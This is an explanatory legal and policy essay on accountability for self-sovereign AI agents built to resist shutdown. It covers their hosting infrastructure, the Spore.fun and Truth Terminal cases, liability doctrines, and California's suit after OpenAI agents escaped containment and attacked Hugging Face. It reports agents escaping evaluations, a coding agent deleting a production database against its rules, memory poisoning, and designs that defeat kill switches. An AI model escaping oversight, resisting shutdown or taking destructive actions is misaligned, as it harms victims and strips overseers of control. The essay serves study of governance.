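# Accountability for autonomous AI agents built to resist being stopped: open legal and regulatory questions

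## What it means for an AI agent to resist intervention, and what accountability requires

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as running software or making payments, with little or no step-by-step human direction. Most agents today run in an account that a person or company pays for, and whoever controls the account can stop the agent by closing it. Some developers, many of them from the cryptocurrency world, have set out to build *self-sovereign agents*, which pay for their own operation, control their own accounts or keys, and have no single party able to shut them down. *Sovereign Agents*, a 2026 report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is subtitled "The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control". Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) relayed a warning that such agents could threaten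 national security.

Agents built to resist being stopped are difficult for the law to handle because law mostly works on people. A court or regulator finds someone responsible, orders that person to act, and punishes anyone who refuses or makes them pay. This works only if the court or regulator can reach the person responsible and that person has some control over the agent. The *developer* builds the model or the agent software, the *deployer* puts a particular agent into operation, and the *principal* is the person or organization on whose behalf it acts. One individual may fill all three roles, or they may be split among parties who have never met. Holding one of these roles does not guarantee control over the agent once it is running. *Intervention* covers every act by which someone outside the agent inspects, corrects, restrains or shuts it down, and developers can design an agent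 to frustrate all of these.

### Disobedient, unstoppable and orphaned agents

An agent can disobey its company and still be easy to switch off. In summer 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations, according to a summary in CNAS's *Reports*. OpenAI's agents reached the networks of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. But Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, points out that the agents' weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) stayed on OpenAI's own computers throughout, so someone could have unplugged the hardware as a last resort. The newsletter calls such agents rogue but not sovereign. Someone has to notice the problem before they can shut an agent down, and these agents got out without any human knowing. Still, the legal position is familiar, because a known company owns the machines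 and can carry out an order to turn them off.

The case is different when someone launches an agent specifically so that nobody can stop it, because its resistance to shutdown is then intended. Hyperdimensional gives a first-hand account of people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents, either as performance art or because they believe computation alone can never be unsafe. This is one writer's account of unnamed people, who may not do what they say. The systems developers have already put online are better evidence, especially an experiment called Spore.fun.

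An agent may also lose its operator without anyone having planned it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that an agent that earns enough to cover its expenses could keep buying computing time after its operator loses interest or disappears. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, use the term "orphaned agent" for one that keeps operating with no party left to monitor, sanction or redirect it. This could happen if a hobbyist dies or a start-up dissolves while the agent's wallet still has money in it. Perhaps nobody did anything wrong beyond failing to plan for this.

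Agents can move from one category to another. A model under test might escape, then find and pay for computing time elsewhere, turning a company's disobedient agent into one that nobody can shut down. Someone who deploys a deliberately unstoppable agent can abandon it the next day, leaving it orphaned. The differences still matter to a court, because poor supervision, a deliberate surrender of control, and a death or bankruptcy point to different defendants or to none.

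### How a deployer loses control

*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026), which is unrelated to the CNAS report of the same title, distinguishes two qualities that people often confuse. Autonomy is the degree to which an agent works without continuous human direction. Sovereignty, in the paper's narrow technical sense, is the degree to which outsiders cannot unilaterally end the agent's operation. A highly capable agent on a rented cloud server is autonomous but not sovereign, because the cloud provider can delete it. Even a program that follows a few rigid rules can be sovereign if it runs where no outsider can unilaterally shut it down. The resistance therefore comes from where the agent runs, and three technologies provide most of it.

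A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers keep synchronized. Every computer runs the program and checks the result against the others, so tampering with one copy does not change the outcome. The person who publishes the contract can include a power to amend or pause it. Without that power, the contract is immutable, and its publisher has no more control over it than anyone else.

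A trusted execution environment is hardware that isolates a running program from the machine's operator. Operators can ordinarily read a computer's memory, copy its passwords and edit its files, but this hardware prevents even a cloud company's administrators from doing so to the program inside. An agent that keeps its cryptographic keys there is therefore the only one that can access them. The hardware can also produce a proof that the program matches an expected version, so outsiders can check that nobody has altered it. The operator can still stop the program by cutting the machine's power.

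An agent that runs on rented computing power can be hard to unplug, because if one hardware owner drops the job, another can take it up. In some markets, owners in many places rent out their hardware for cryptocurrency tokens, and software matches jobs to machines. Nobody has to approve a customer, and an owner who hosts a sealed program cannot tell what it is. The deployer can also lose its last means of control, the agent's money. Whoever has the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the funds in it, so when the only copy of the key is inside sealed hardware, the deployer cannot stop the agent by taking back its funds.

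None of these is enough on its own. Hu and Rong call an agent's overall resistance *infrastructural hardness*. They treat it as a spectrum, because an agent with its keys in sealed hardware and its money on a blockchain may still depend on an ordinary company for something essential. They also conclude, contrary to more fatalistic accounts, that an agent's sovereignty is borrowed, because anyone who can change the infrastructure can affect every agent that runs on it, whether or not the deployer can.

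### Four properties and four levels

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties, and the definition is exact enough to test real systems against. *Operational independence* means that the agent carries out tasks without real-time human oversight. *Resource autonomy* means that it acquires, manages and spends enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed human sponsor. *Persistence* means that it can move or copy itself between providers, which makes it difficult in practice for any one actor to shut it down. *Adaptive capability* means that it can change its behavior, strategies or tools as conditions change.

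The definition does not require consciousness or self-chosen goals. Qu and colleagues assume that a developer sets the top-level objective, such as making money, and that the agent changes only its methods. An agent meets the persistence requirement if no single actor can readily end it, even if several acting together could.

They expect the properties to arrive in stages, and set out four levels.

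| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts, computing power and money | Ending the process or revoking its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds funds and expects to earn at least what it costs to run | Shutting down the one host or account it depends on |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Starts copies on new machines and hands on its keys, memory and policies | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
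| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also tests and installs changes to its own strategies, tools and code | Nothing within the power of one administrator |

The step from level 1 to level 2 is a matter of arithmetic. Over some period, say a week, the agent needs

expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + server rental + transaction fees + failed attempts

The last item is included because an agent that botches a job has to pay for the work again. Figures collected by Qu and colleagues illustrate how small the margin can be. One developer reported an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Running one cheap model costs roughly a dollar an hour, or $168 for a week without a break. The two figures come from different systems, so this is only an illustration, but the difference would leave $32 for all other expenses.

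A developer's control over an agent also depends on who can access its wallet. Qu and colleagues describe one arrangement in which all copies of an agent share a wallet with the developer, who can hamper them by withdrawing the funds. In another, each copy has a private wallet and passes surplus earnings to the developer as a kind of tax. In the most detached version, each copy keeps its own money and the developer gets nothing. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to come first, because developers profit from them. If they are right, many early self-sovereign agents will still have a human beneficiary.

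Qu and colleagues do not assign levels to existing systems, but in April 2026 they described most agents as dependent on resources that a human operator supplies, which fits their description of level 1. They count a few projects, including Truth Terminal and Spore.fun, as partial forms of self-sovereignty and acknowledge that no full form exists yet. Hyperdimensional, writing after the events of the summer, says that frontier AI systems "may well possess these capabilities already". The two judgments are compatible because Qu and colleagues are describing what people have put into operation, while Hyperdimensional is describing what the best models could do.

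The main obstacle Qu and colleagues identify is money. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a test of whether agents can complete real freelance projects, on which leading agents succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. That result dates from 2025 and is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) provides more recent but much less systematic evidence. It describes more than a dozen emails that agents from a company called iLands sent to the technology site Futurism over six weeks, most of them asking for paid work. According to one email, the agent had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20, and its service listing had drawn no orders in 26 days. These emails prove little about the market as a whole, and the agents ran on a budget inside iLands' own platform, so they were not self-sovereign. But the emails do show an attempt at level 2 failing for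 lack of revenue, as Qu and colleagues would expect.

### Truth Terminal and Spore.fun

Truth Terminal made the idea famous. Andy Ayrey, a researcher and artist, built it on Llama, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter), and gave it what CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* describes as "limited autonomy" to post on the social network X. It began posting in June 2024. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin after it asked for money, and admirers launched a cryptocurrency token, GOAT, based on its posts. By October the agent's holdings were worth over a million dollars on paper. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*, placed the affair somewhere between performance art, experimental alignment research and a pump-and-dump scheme, which seems fair.

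Truth Terminal showed that an agent can attract a fortune, but it is a weak example of an agent beyond control. Hu and Rong note that X could have suspended its account at any time, and that its money came as gifts. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) reports that Ayrey, its maker, later considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the agent's assets, with a board of trustees to guide it. That plan makes sense only if somebody can still move the assets, so the case does not show that an agent can keep a fortune against its maker's will.

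Spore.fun comes much closer. Its agents run in sealed hardware on Phala, a network that rents out such machines, and each starts by issuing its own token on the Solana blockchain to pay for its computing time. When the token's market value crosses a threshold, the agent produces offspring that vary randomly in traits such as posting frequency and prompt wording. Hu and Rong report that the experiment has run to five generations. They also claim that even the original deployers cannot inspect the agents' processes, seize their funds or terminate their execution, which is the strongest claim in this literature about any working system.

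In the interviews that Hu and colleagues published in 2025, however, a developer at a decentralized cloud company, identified only as P5, said, "We added a kill-switch to SPORE.FUN." If an agent's market value falls for two weeks, its health score drops and the server stops running it.

Both statements could be true. The rule P5 describes is automatic, so a deployer might still have no way to end a thriving agent at will. But the claim that deployers cannot terminate the agents needs qualifying, and it is odd that Hu and Rong, who also co-wrote the interview study, make it in 2026 without the qualification. "We added" implies that at some point people could decide when these agents would stop. A court would want to know whether they could do so only before launch or also afterward. If they could add the rule while agents were already running, they had far more control than the word "sovereign"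 allows. If they wrote it in before launch, the agents are as closed to intervention as Hu and Rong maintain, and the expiry condition is fixed too.

Spore.fun also does not fit neatly on the four-level ladder. It has the copying found at level 3, but its income is precarious. Qu and colleagues observe that most such projects depend on a single source of income, typically the sale of novelty tokens, and so remain fragile and adapt poorly.

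### Why builders want agents free of human control

Hu and colleagues studied why anyone would want an agent that resists being stopped. They interviewed thirteen people with experience deploying such agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and analyzed ten public recordings of talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum summit on agents. Most of the interviewees came through personal referrals, and most were developers or founders. The sample is reasonable for learning how builders understand their work, but it doesn't show how well the agents work or how people who lost money on them feel.

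The main motive was trust, which rested on distrust of other people. AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do", said one developer. Another said that people who buy a token worry that its creator will sell everything at once and vanish, which the creator cannot do if only the agent holds the keys. P5 made the same point about depositors, who want proof that nobody will hijack the agent holding their money. Others disliked the concentration of power in centralized systems, or liked the idea of a manager that never leaves. For these builders, giving up control makes a promise believable. Evading the police was hardly a motive, at least in what they told the interviewers.

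These agents run on large language models, which make mistakes, invent facts and can be manipulated. On Spore.fun, P5 recalled, outsiders flooded an agent's Twitter feed with messages about a token called Betty until the agent's memory recorded the token as its own. The operator of an ordinary agent would correct the memory or restart the program. In sealed hardware, the protection that stops a dishonest owner from tampering with an agent also stops an honest owner from fixing it. Hu and colleagues call this a paradox, because builders remove the need to trust a human operator but must then trust a machine that has not been shown to be reliable. Adding a kill switch would restore the human control the builders meant to remove. One interviewee also doubted that anyone could prove an agent had shut down permanently.

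The dilemma is real, though perhaps less strict than Hu and colleagues suggest. Token holders fear theft, but the power to halt an agent need not include the power to empty its wallet. Requiring several people to act together to halt it would also leave any single owner little room to cheat. Interviewees proposed similar safeguards. One suggested human "counselors" with a veto over unusual or high-risk actions, and another suggested a group whose members could jointly freeze an agent. Whoever holds the power to freeze an agent can still abuse it, through sabotage or blackmail, and a court may not be able to reach the whole group. But these are ordinary problems of institutional design and do not make the dilemma unsolvable.

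Agents also fall short of this ambition in practice. One interviewee pointed out that the AI models do not run on a blockchain and that agents do much of their work on centralized platforms. Another said that most of today's agents stop working once someone cuts off their data feeds or access to outside software.

### Identify, explain, compensate, stop

Holding someone to account for an agent's actions requires identifying who is responsible, getting an explanation of what happened and why, compensating those harmed, and stopping the agent from doing it again. One lawsuit against a company over an ordinary product can do much to achieve all four, but with a self-sovereign agent, any one of them can fail even if the others succeed.

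Identification fails when the deployer uses a pseudonym. A blockchain wallet address is public, but its owner's identity may not be. Identifying who is responsible is even harder when agents produce offspring, since no person decides to create a particular descendant. Some builders accept that they are answerable. "We control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does", one told Hu and colleagues, speaking of an agent whose token somebody else had launched. The argument is sensible, but it also gives builders a reason to give up that control, since they might then avoid responsibility.

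Sealed hardware makes the agent's actions harder to explain because an investigator can't watch it at work, but the blockchain publicly records every payment and vote the agent makes there. A court might well get a better account of what the agent did than it would get from a private company, but a worse account of why the agent did it.

Compensation requires a defendant with money. The agent may have plenty, but nobody can sue it because it lacks legal personality, the capacity to hold legal rights or duties in one's own name. The deployer may be missing or judgment-proof (too poor to pay what a court awards).

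These agents differ from other machines in how hard they are to stop. Hu and Rong observe that earlier philosophers writing about responsibility for machines focused on whom to blame and usually assumed that somebody could still turn the machine off. A deployer who has given up the keys to an agent cannot stop it, even if they regret deploying it and cooperate fully with the judge.

Hu and Rong name the two breakdowns that matter most. The *accountability gap* occurs when no one can be identified to answer for what an agent does. Their example is an agent that someone launches under a pseudonym, on a model that unknown people have modified, with rented computing power and its own wallet. The *incapacitation gap* occurs when a responsible person is known but acting against that person does not stop the agent. Their example is Tornado Cash, a non-AI service for obscuring cryptocurrency payments,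 which kept running after a court sentenced one of its founders to more than five years in prison.

Either gap can occur without the other. An anonymous agent on an ordinary cloud server creates an accountability gap because its victims have nobody to sue, but the cloud company can still delete it. An unstoppable agent with a known, wealthy deployer creates an incapacitation gap because the harm continues even if the deployer pays for all of it. OpenAI's disobedient agents created neither gap. A deliberately unstoppable agent creates an incapacitation gap by design, and also an accountability gap if its deployer stays hidden. An orphaned agent creates an accountability gap, and whether anyone can stop it depends on where it runs.

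Hu and Rong go further and argue that with fully decentralized AI "the category of responsible agent is absent". This is an overstatement, because somebody launched the first Spore.fun agent and somebody will have launched the next such system, even if that person is only identified later or never. Their argument is stronger for an agent several generations removed from any human decision, because a court could know the name of everyone involved and still be unsure what each person had done wrong.

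There are four views on how to handle agents that resist being stopped. The first is that people and companies should answer for the agent, and the law should ensure that someone can always be held accountable. The second is that the agent itself should be answerable, with assets and duties in its own name. The third is that the services an agent depends on, such as those that supply its computing power and move its money, should have control over it. The fourth is that nobody should build or release such agents.

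## The view that people and companies should answer for the agent

On this view, an AI agent is a tool, however long it runs without supervision, and any harm it does can be traced to a person or company that built, launched or profited from it. Courts have long dealt with people who injure others through machines, animals and employees. They can likewise ask who was careless with an agent and who should pay for the harm.

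The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of American case law that judges often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions in a way its user never expected, the user is in the same legal position as the owner of any other faulty instrument. Supporters also argue that a company that could blame its software would have less reason to make it safe, and that victims could not collect damages from the software because it cannot legally own a bank account.

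### Software as an instrument

In the best-known ruling on this point, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. But Air Canada did not accept applications after travel, and it refused the refund. It argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the claim, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called it "a remarkable submission". Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading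 and careless, and that reasonable reliance on it had led to a loss. Rivers found all of this and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The ruling is a weak precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and Air Canada gave no reason why a chatbot's words should not count as its own. The ruling also depends on Air Canada's control of the chatbot, which Rivers described as "just a part of Air Canada's website". That reasoning may not apply to an agent running in sealed hardware on a machine that a stranger rents out.

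California has since put the principle into a statute that applies regardless of who runs the system. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The prohibition took effect on January 1, 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted". It creates no new duty. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)*, notes that Californians already answer for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to someone else's fault.

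The statute bars the deployer of an unstoppable agent from arguing that the AI acted by itself, but lets the deployer argue that they could not have foreseen what it would do. Much the same testimony could support either argument, so judges will have to decide how far deployers can recast the barred argument as a claim about foreseeability.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, gave this view its most prominent endorsement at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody responds, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that Ferguson thinks it is too early for new laws and sees calling agents independent actors as a way for companies to avoid liability. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate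 Alibi* that he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman. The White House takes a similar view and prefers lawsuits to new rules, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

Ferguson's factual claim is weaker than his legal one. He said that companies had described systems slipping out of human control, but audit trails later showed that the systems had done what they were told. Brinsa describes a counterexample from April 2026. A coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds, although PocketOS had given it explicit safety rules. The agent broke its instructions but stayed within the access that people had given it. A court could hold somebody liable for granting that access without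 finding that the agent had followed its instructions.

Ferguson's position also protects many developers. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that a company selling a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses does wrong only if it knows or has reason to know that the customer will break the law with it. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025. For self-sovereign agents, this reasoning would usually spare the developer of a general-purpose agent program and leave the deployer liable, who may have much less money.

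Others doubt that existing law is enough. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, wrote in August that nobody could yet say who answers for an agent that breaks into a company unprompted. One difficulty is intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws extend poorly to agents, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that the main federal statute requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. A deployer who never wanted a break-in lacks that intent, and a tool has no intent of its own. Treating software as only a tool therefore rules out some of the laws written for human wrongdoers and leaves those that don't require intent.

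### A $50 million theft under four doctrines

Suppose a programmer builds an agent on an open-weight model and gives it one goal, to earn money by trading. She runs it in sealed hardware, keeps no copy of its keys and includes no means of stopping it. She receives a share of its profits. Eight months later, the agent exploits a flaw in a lending service and moves $50 million of customers' cryptocurrency to its own wallet. She did not tell it to steal. The victims know who she is, though real victims may not, and they sue her in an American court.

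Their most natural claim is *negligence*. They must prove that she owed them a duty of care, that she breached it, that the breach caused their loss, and that the loss is of a kind the law compensates. American lawyers often explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a drifting barge. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the reduction it brings in the probability of harm, and L is the size of the harm. Imagine that a safeguard, consisting of monitoring and a way to halt the agent, costs $100,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $50 million theft from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. These figures are invented, but they show the reasoning. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of 1.5 percent of $50 million, or $750,000 a year, for $100,000. Leaving it out was careless.

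Giving up control therefore helps the programmer only if the court judges her conduct on the night of the theft, when she could do nothing, and counts against her if the court judges the launch. The victims would rightly ask the court to judge the launch. A driver who removes the brakes is at fault for setting off, and people usually cannot excuse a failure to act by pointing to an inability they carelessly caused.

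Causation also favors the victims more than it may first appear. When a careless person leaves a door open and a thief walks in, the thief's free choice can relieve the careless person of liability. But if software is never a wrongdoer, the agent's theft does not count as a thief's free choice and cannot relieve the programmer of liability in this way. She would do better to blame a human. If an outsider had planted a false memory in her agent, as happened on Spore.fun, AB 316 would let her raise that person's fault. She could also argue that theft was unforeseeable, but the victims would need to show only that this general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the particular flaw that the agent exploited.

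A bigger obstacle is that American courts often reject negligence claims from strangers who have lost only money, because one careless act can cause such losses to an unlimited number of people. The customers would reply that someone took their property, which is different from a fall in profits. A judge who disagreed could dismiss the case without considering the missing safeguard.

*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs even when the employer did nothing wrong. The plaintiff must show an employment relationship, a wrong by the employee, and a connection to the job. An agent's theft could meet the third requirement, since an agent that steals to make money is pursuing the goal it was given. It does not meet the first two, because software is not a person and so can be neither an employee nor a wrongdoer. Courts could extend the doctrine by analogy, but liability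 would still depend on whether the employer had the right to control how the work was done, which companies usually lack over independent contractors and so are usually not liable for them. Giving up control of the agent therefore helps the programmer more under this doctrine than under any other. This result is consistent with the tool view, because vicarious liability requires a wrong by somebody other than the employer.

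Under *product liability*, a business that sells a defective product must pay for the harm the product does to people or property, often without proof that the business was careless. The victims must show that a commercial seller sold a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In many states, they prove that a design was defective by pointing to a reasonable alternative, and an obvious alternative here is the same agent with a way to halt it. Builders like those whom Hu and colleagues interviewed would reply that buyers wanted an agent without an off switch, but the lending service's customers bought nothing from the programmer.

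Giving up control thus counts against her on the agent's design but relieves her of any duty to repair it later. Her better defense is that she sold nothing, since she ran the agent herself. American courts also have not settled when software counts as a product, and they generally leave purely financial losses to other areas of law. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT may offer more guidance. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) includes strict liability, negligence and public nuisance in its list of the claims.

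*Strict liability*, a duty to pay for harm even when the defendant took reasonable care, also applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* requires that the activity be uncommon and that it create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. An unstoppable agent is a promising candidate because no amount of care by the deployer can reduce the danger after launch. Giving up control is then close to being the reason for liability. But physical harm means injury to people, land or tangible things, so the doctrine might apply if the agent had disabled a pumping station and flooded a street, but it does not naturally extend to a stolen balance on a blockchain.

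If the programmer received part of the $50 million as her share of the profits, the victims would still have a simpler claim, because they could demand that part back whether or not she had been careless. This claim matters because Qu and colleagues expect the first self-sustaining agents to pay their developers.

### Releasing the agent as the wrongful act

A deployer who cannot stop an agent may feel it is unfair to answer for everything it later does. Supporters of this view reply that the deployer did wrong by launching it. Animal law is a good test of this reply because judges and legislators have had centuries to consider property that moves by itself and sometimes escapes.

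In England and Wales, the Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the damage it does, however careful the keeper was. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and if, unless restrained, its adults are likely to do severe damage or any damage they do is likely to be severe. A keeper who no longer owns or possesses the animal, whether it escaped or was released, remains liable until somebody else becomes its keeper.

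Ownership follows a different rule. In *Mullett v. Bradley* (1898), a New York court held that a man who had brought a sea lion from the Pacific no longer owned it once it escaped into the Atlantic. So a deployer might truthfully say that she no longer owns the agent or its money. The English statute shows that the law can accept this and still hold her responsible.

I do not expect courts to extend these rules to software without legislation. Animal law classifies animals by species, and everyone knows that tigers are dangerous. "Agents without an off switch" is a much more varied class, which includes programs that only publish blog posts. A legislature would have to define the dangerous ones, perhaps as those that resist shutdown and can also move money or break into computers. The rules also developed around physical harms such as bites, trampling and broken fences. American law limits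 a keeper's strict liability to harm that comes from the dangerous tendencies of the animal's class, and no judge has had to decide whether theft is a dangerous tendency of these agents.

Offspring are a harder case still. The English provision continues the liability of someone who used to keep *the animal*, and it is doubtful that this covers young born after the escape, since the former keeper never owned them. A statute could make the original deployer the keeper of all of an agent's descendants, but it would have to do so explicitly.

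The reply answers the complaint about fairness when the release was deliberate. It is weaker when the operator did not intend the agent to outlive them. A hobbyist who dies with money still in the agent's wallet may have been careless at most, and the heirs will usually have divided the estate long before the agent does any damage.

### The EU directive and the manufacturer's control

The European Union will soon apply a broader rule under its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. The directive treats software as a product, a question still unsettled in American courts. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) explains that the maker of an AI system counts as a manufacturer and owes compensation for harm from a defect without proof of fault. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence,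 and can presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Those powers would help a claimant whose evidence is sealed inside hardware.

The directive would not help much with the $50 million. Only individuals can claim under it, so the lending service could not. It covers personal injury, property damage and the loss of data that the victim does not use for work, and it leaves purely financial loss to national law. A thief who transfers digital coins does not destroy any data, so the customers would have to persuade a court that the transfer damaged their property, and that argument seems weak.

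A different accident is easier to bring within the rules. Suppose a company sells agents, and one of them takes over a home computer for its processing power and wipes a family's photographs. The family must prove that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the loss. The manufacturer's control then affects the claim in three ways:

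1. A court normally judges safety as of the day the product went on the market. If the manufacturer kept control afterward, the court uses the day that control ended.
2. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defense if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control.
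3. Control includes the mere ability to supply updates, whether or not the manufacturer uses it.

The rules give developers an incentive to give up control of their agents. A company that can update its agents remains exposed to liability for every safety patch it fails to send, while one that destroys its own access on the day of sale cannot be at fault for missing patches, because it cannot send them. Hennis writes that in the European approach liability "follows control", which is sensible for an office agent but awkward for an agent designed so that nobody has control.

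The incentive is weaker than it looks, because the inability to stop the agent is a feature of the product from the first day. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should also remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. I think a family relying on both points would probably win against a company that sold an unstoppable agent to the public, though no court has yet decided such a case. A later victim could be too late to claim, because the right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product went on the market, and the agent could still be running then.

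The directive also excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes an agent program for free is not a manufacturer. If a company builds the program into something it sells, the company, not the hobbyist, answers for it. Hennis adds that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available or puts it into service, becomes its manufacturer. That covers a business that alters an open-weight model and sells the result. It may not cover an individual who alters one and releases it as art, because putting a product into service means using it in the course of a commercial activity.

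Self-sovereign agents will make this boundary hard to draw. A developer might publish the code for free while holding a large share of the agent's token, or collect the surplus that Qu and colleagues compare to a tax. Either arrangement looks commercial to me. A developer who takes nothing falls outside the directive, even though an agent with no human beneficiary is the most detached kind.

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, the kind that victims of the $50 million theft would bring. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Victims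 of financial harm in Europe must now rely on each member state's own fault rules, without that help in proving causation.

### OpenAI, Hugging Face and foreseeable harm

California is now testing the argument from foreseeable harm against OpenAI. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a research environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack that involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

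California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, under the state's unfair competition statute and public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers the community. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. The case is less than three weeks old, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

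Bonta's central claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The complaint also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped. If the state can prove this, it will have strong evidence, because a company that has seen one escape can hardly claim that it could not foresee another. The complaint also cites OpenAI's statement to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but only the episodes before the attack can show what the company should have expected in July.

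The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". This is consistent with its claim that the harm was foreseeable, because a developer can foresee that an agent may cause harm without being able to predict exactly what it will do. If the court accepts this, developers will find it harder to use an agent's unpredictability as an excuse, and they will have less room to make the foreseeability arguments that AB 316 still allows.

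Ferguson holds companies responsible because agents do as they are told, while Bonta holds OpenAI responsible because it kept testing agents that, he alleges, fail to follow instructions. Bonta's argument is the stronger basis for this view because it still applies when an agent does disobey. The federal government may also act. Zweifel-Keegan notes reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems for safety.

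Even if California won completely, the result would settle little about agents that nobody can stop, because OpenAI can obey an order to test its models differently. If Bonta sued the programmer with the trading agent, he could obtain the same order, but she would have no way to carry it out.

### When the deployer cannot pay

If the programmer is judgment-proof, meaning she has too little money to cover the damages, she might lose in court and still pay almost nothing. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this not only leaves victims undercompensated but also gives the defendant less reason to be careful, since she can't lose more than she has.

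In the negligence example, the chance of a $50 million theft is 2 percent a year without the safeguard and 0.5 percent with it, and the safeguard costs $100,000 a year. Under strict liability, a deployer's expected yearly payment is the chance of the theft multiplied by $50 million or by her total assets, whichever is smaller.

| Deployer's assets | Expected yearly payment without safeguard | Expected yearly payment with safeguard | Yearly saving | Share of the $50 million that victims recover |
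|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 | 100% |
| $10 million | $200,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | 20% |
| $1 million | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 | 2% |
| $200,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 | 0.4% |

A deployer with $10 million will buy the safeguard, because it costs $100,000 and saves her $150,000, but a deployer with $1 million will not. The threshold is $100,000 ÷ 0.015, or about $6.7 million. Under a negligence rule it falls to $5 million, because a deployer who buys the safeguard has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, but few hobbyists have even that much.

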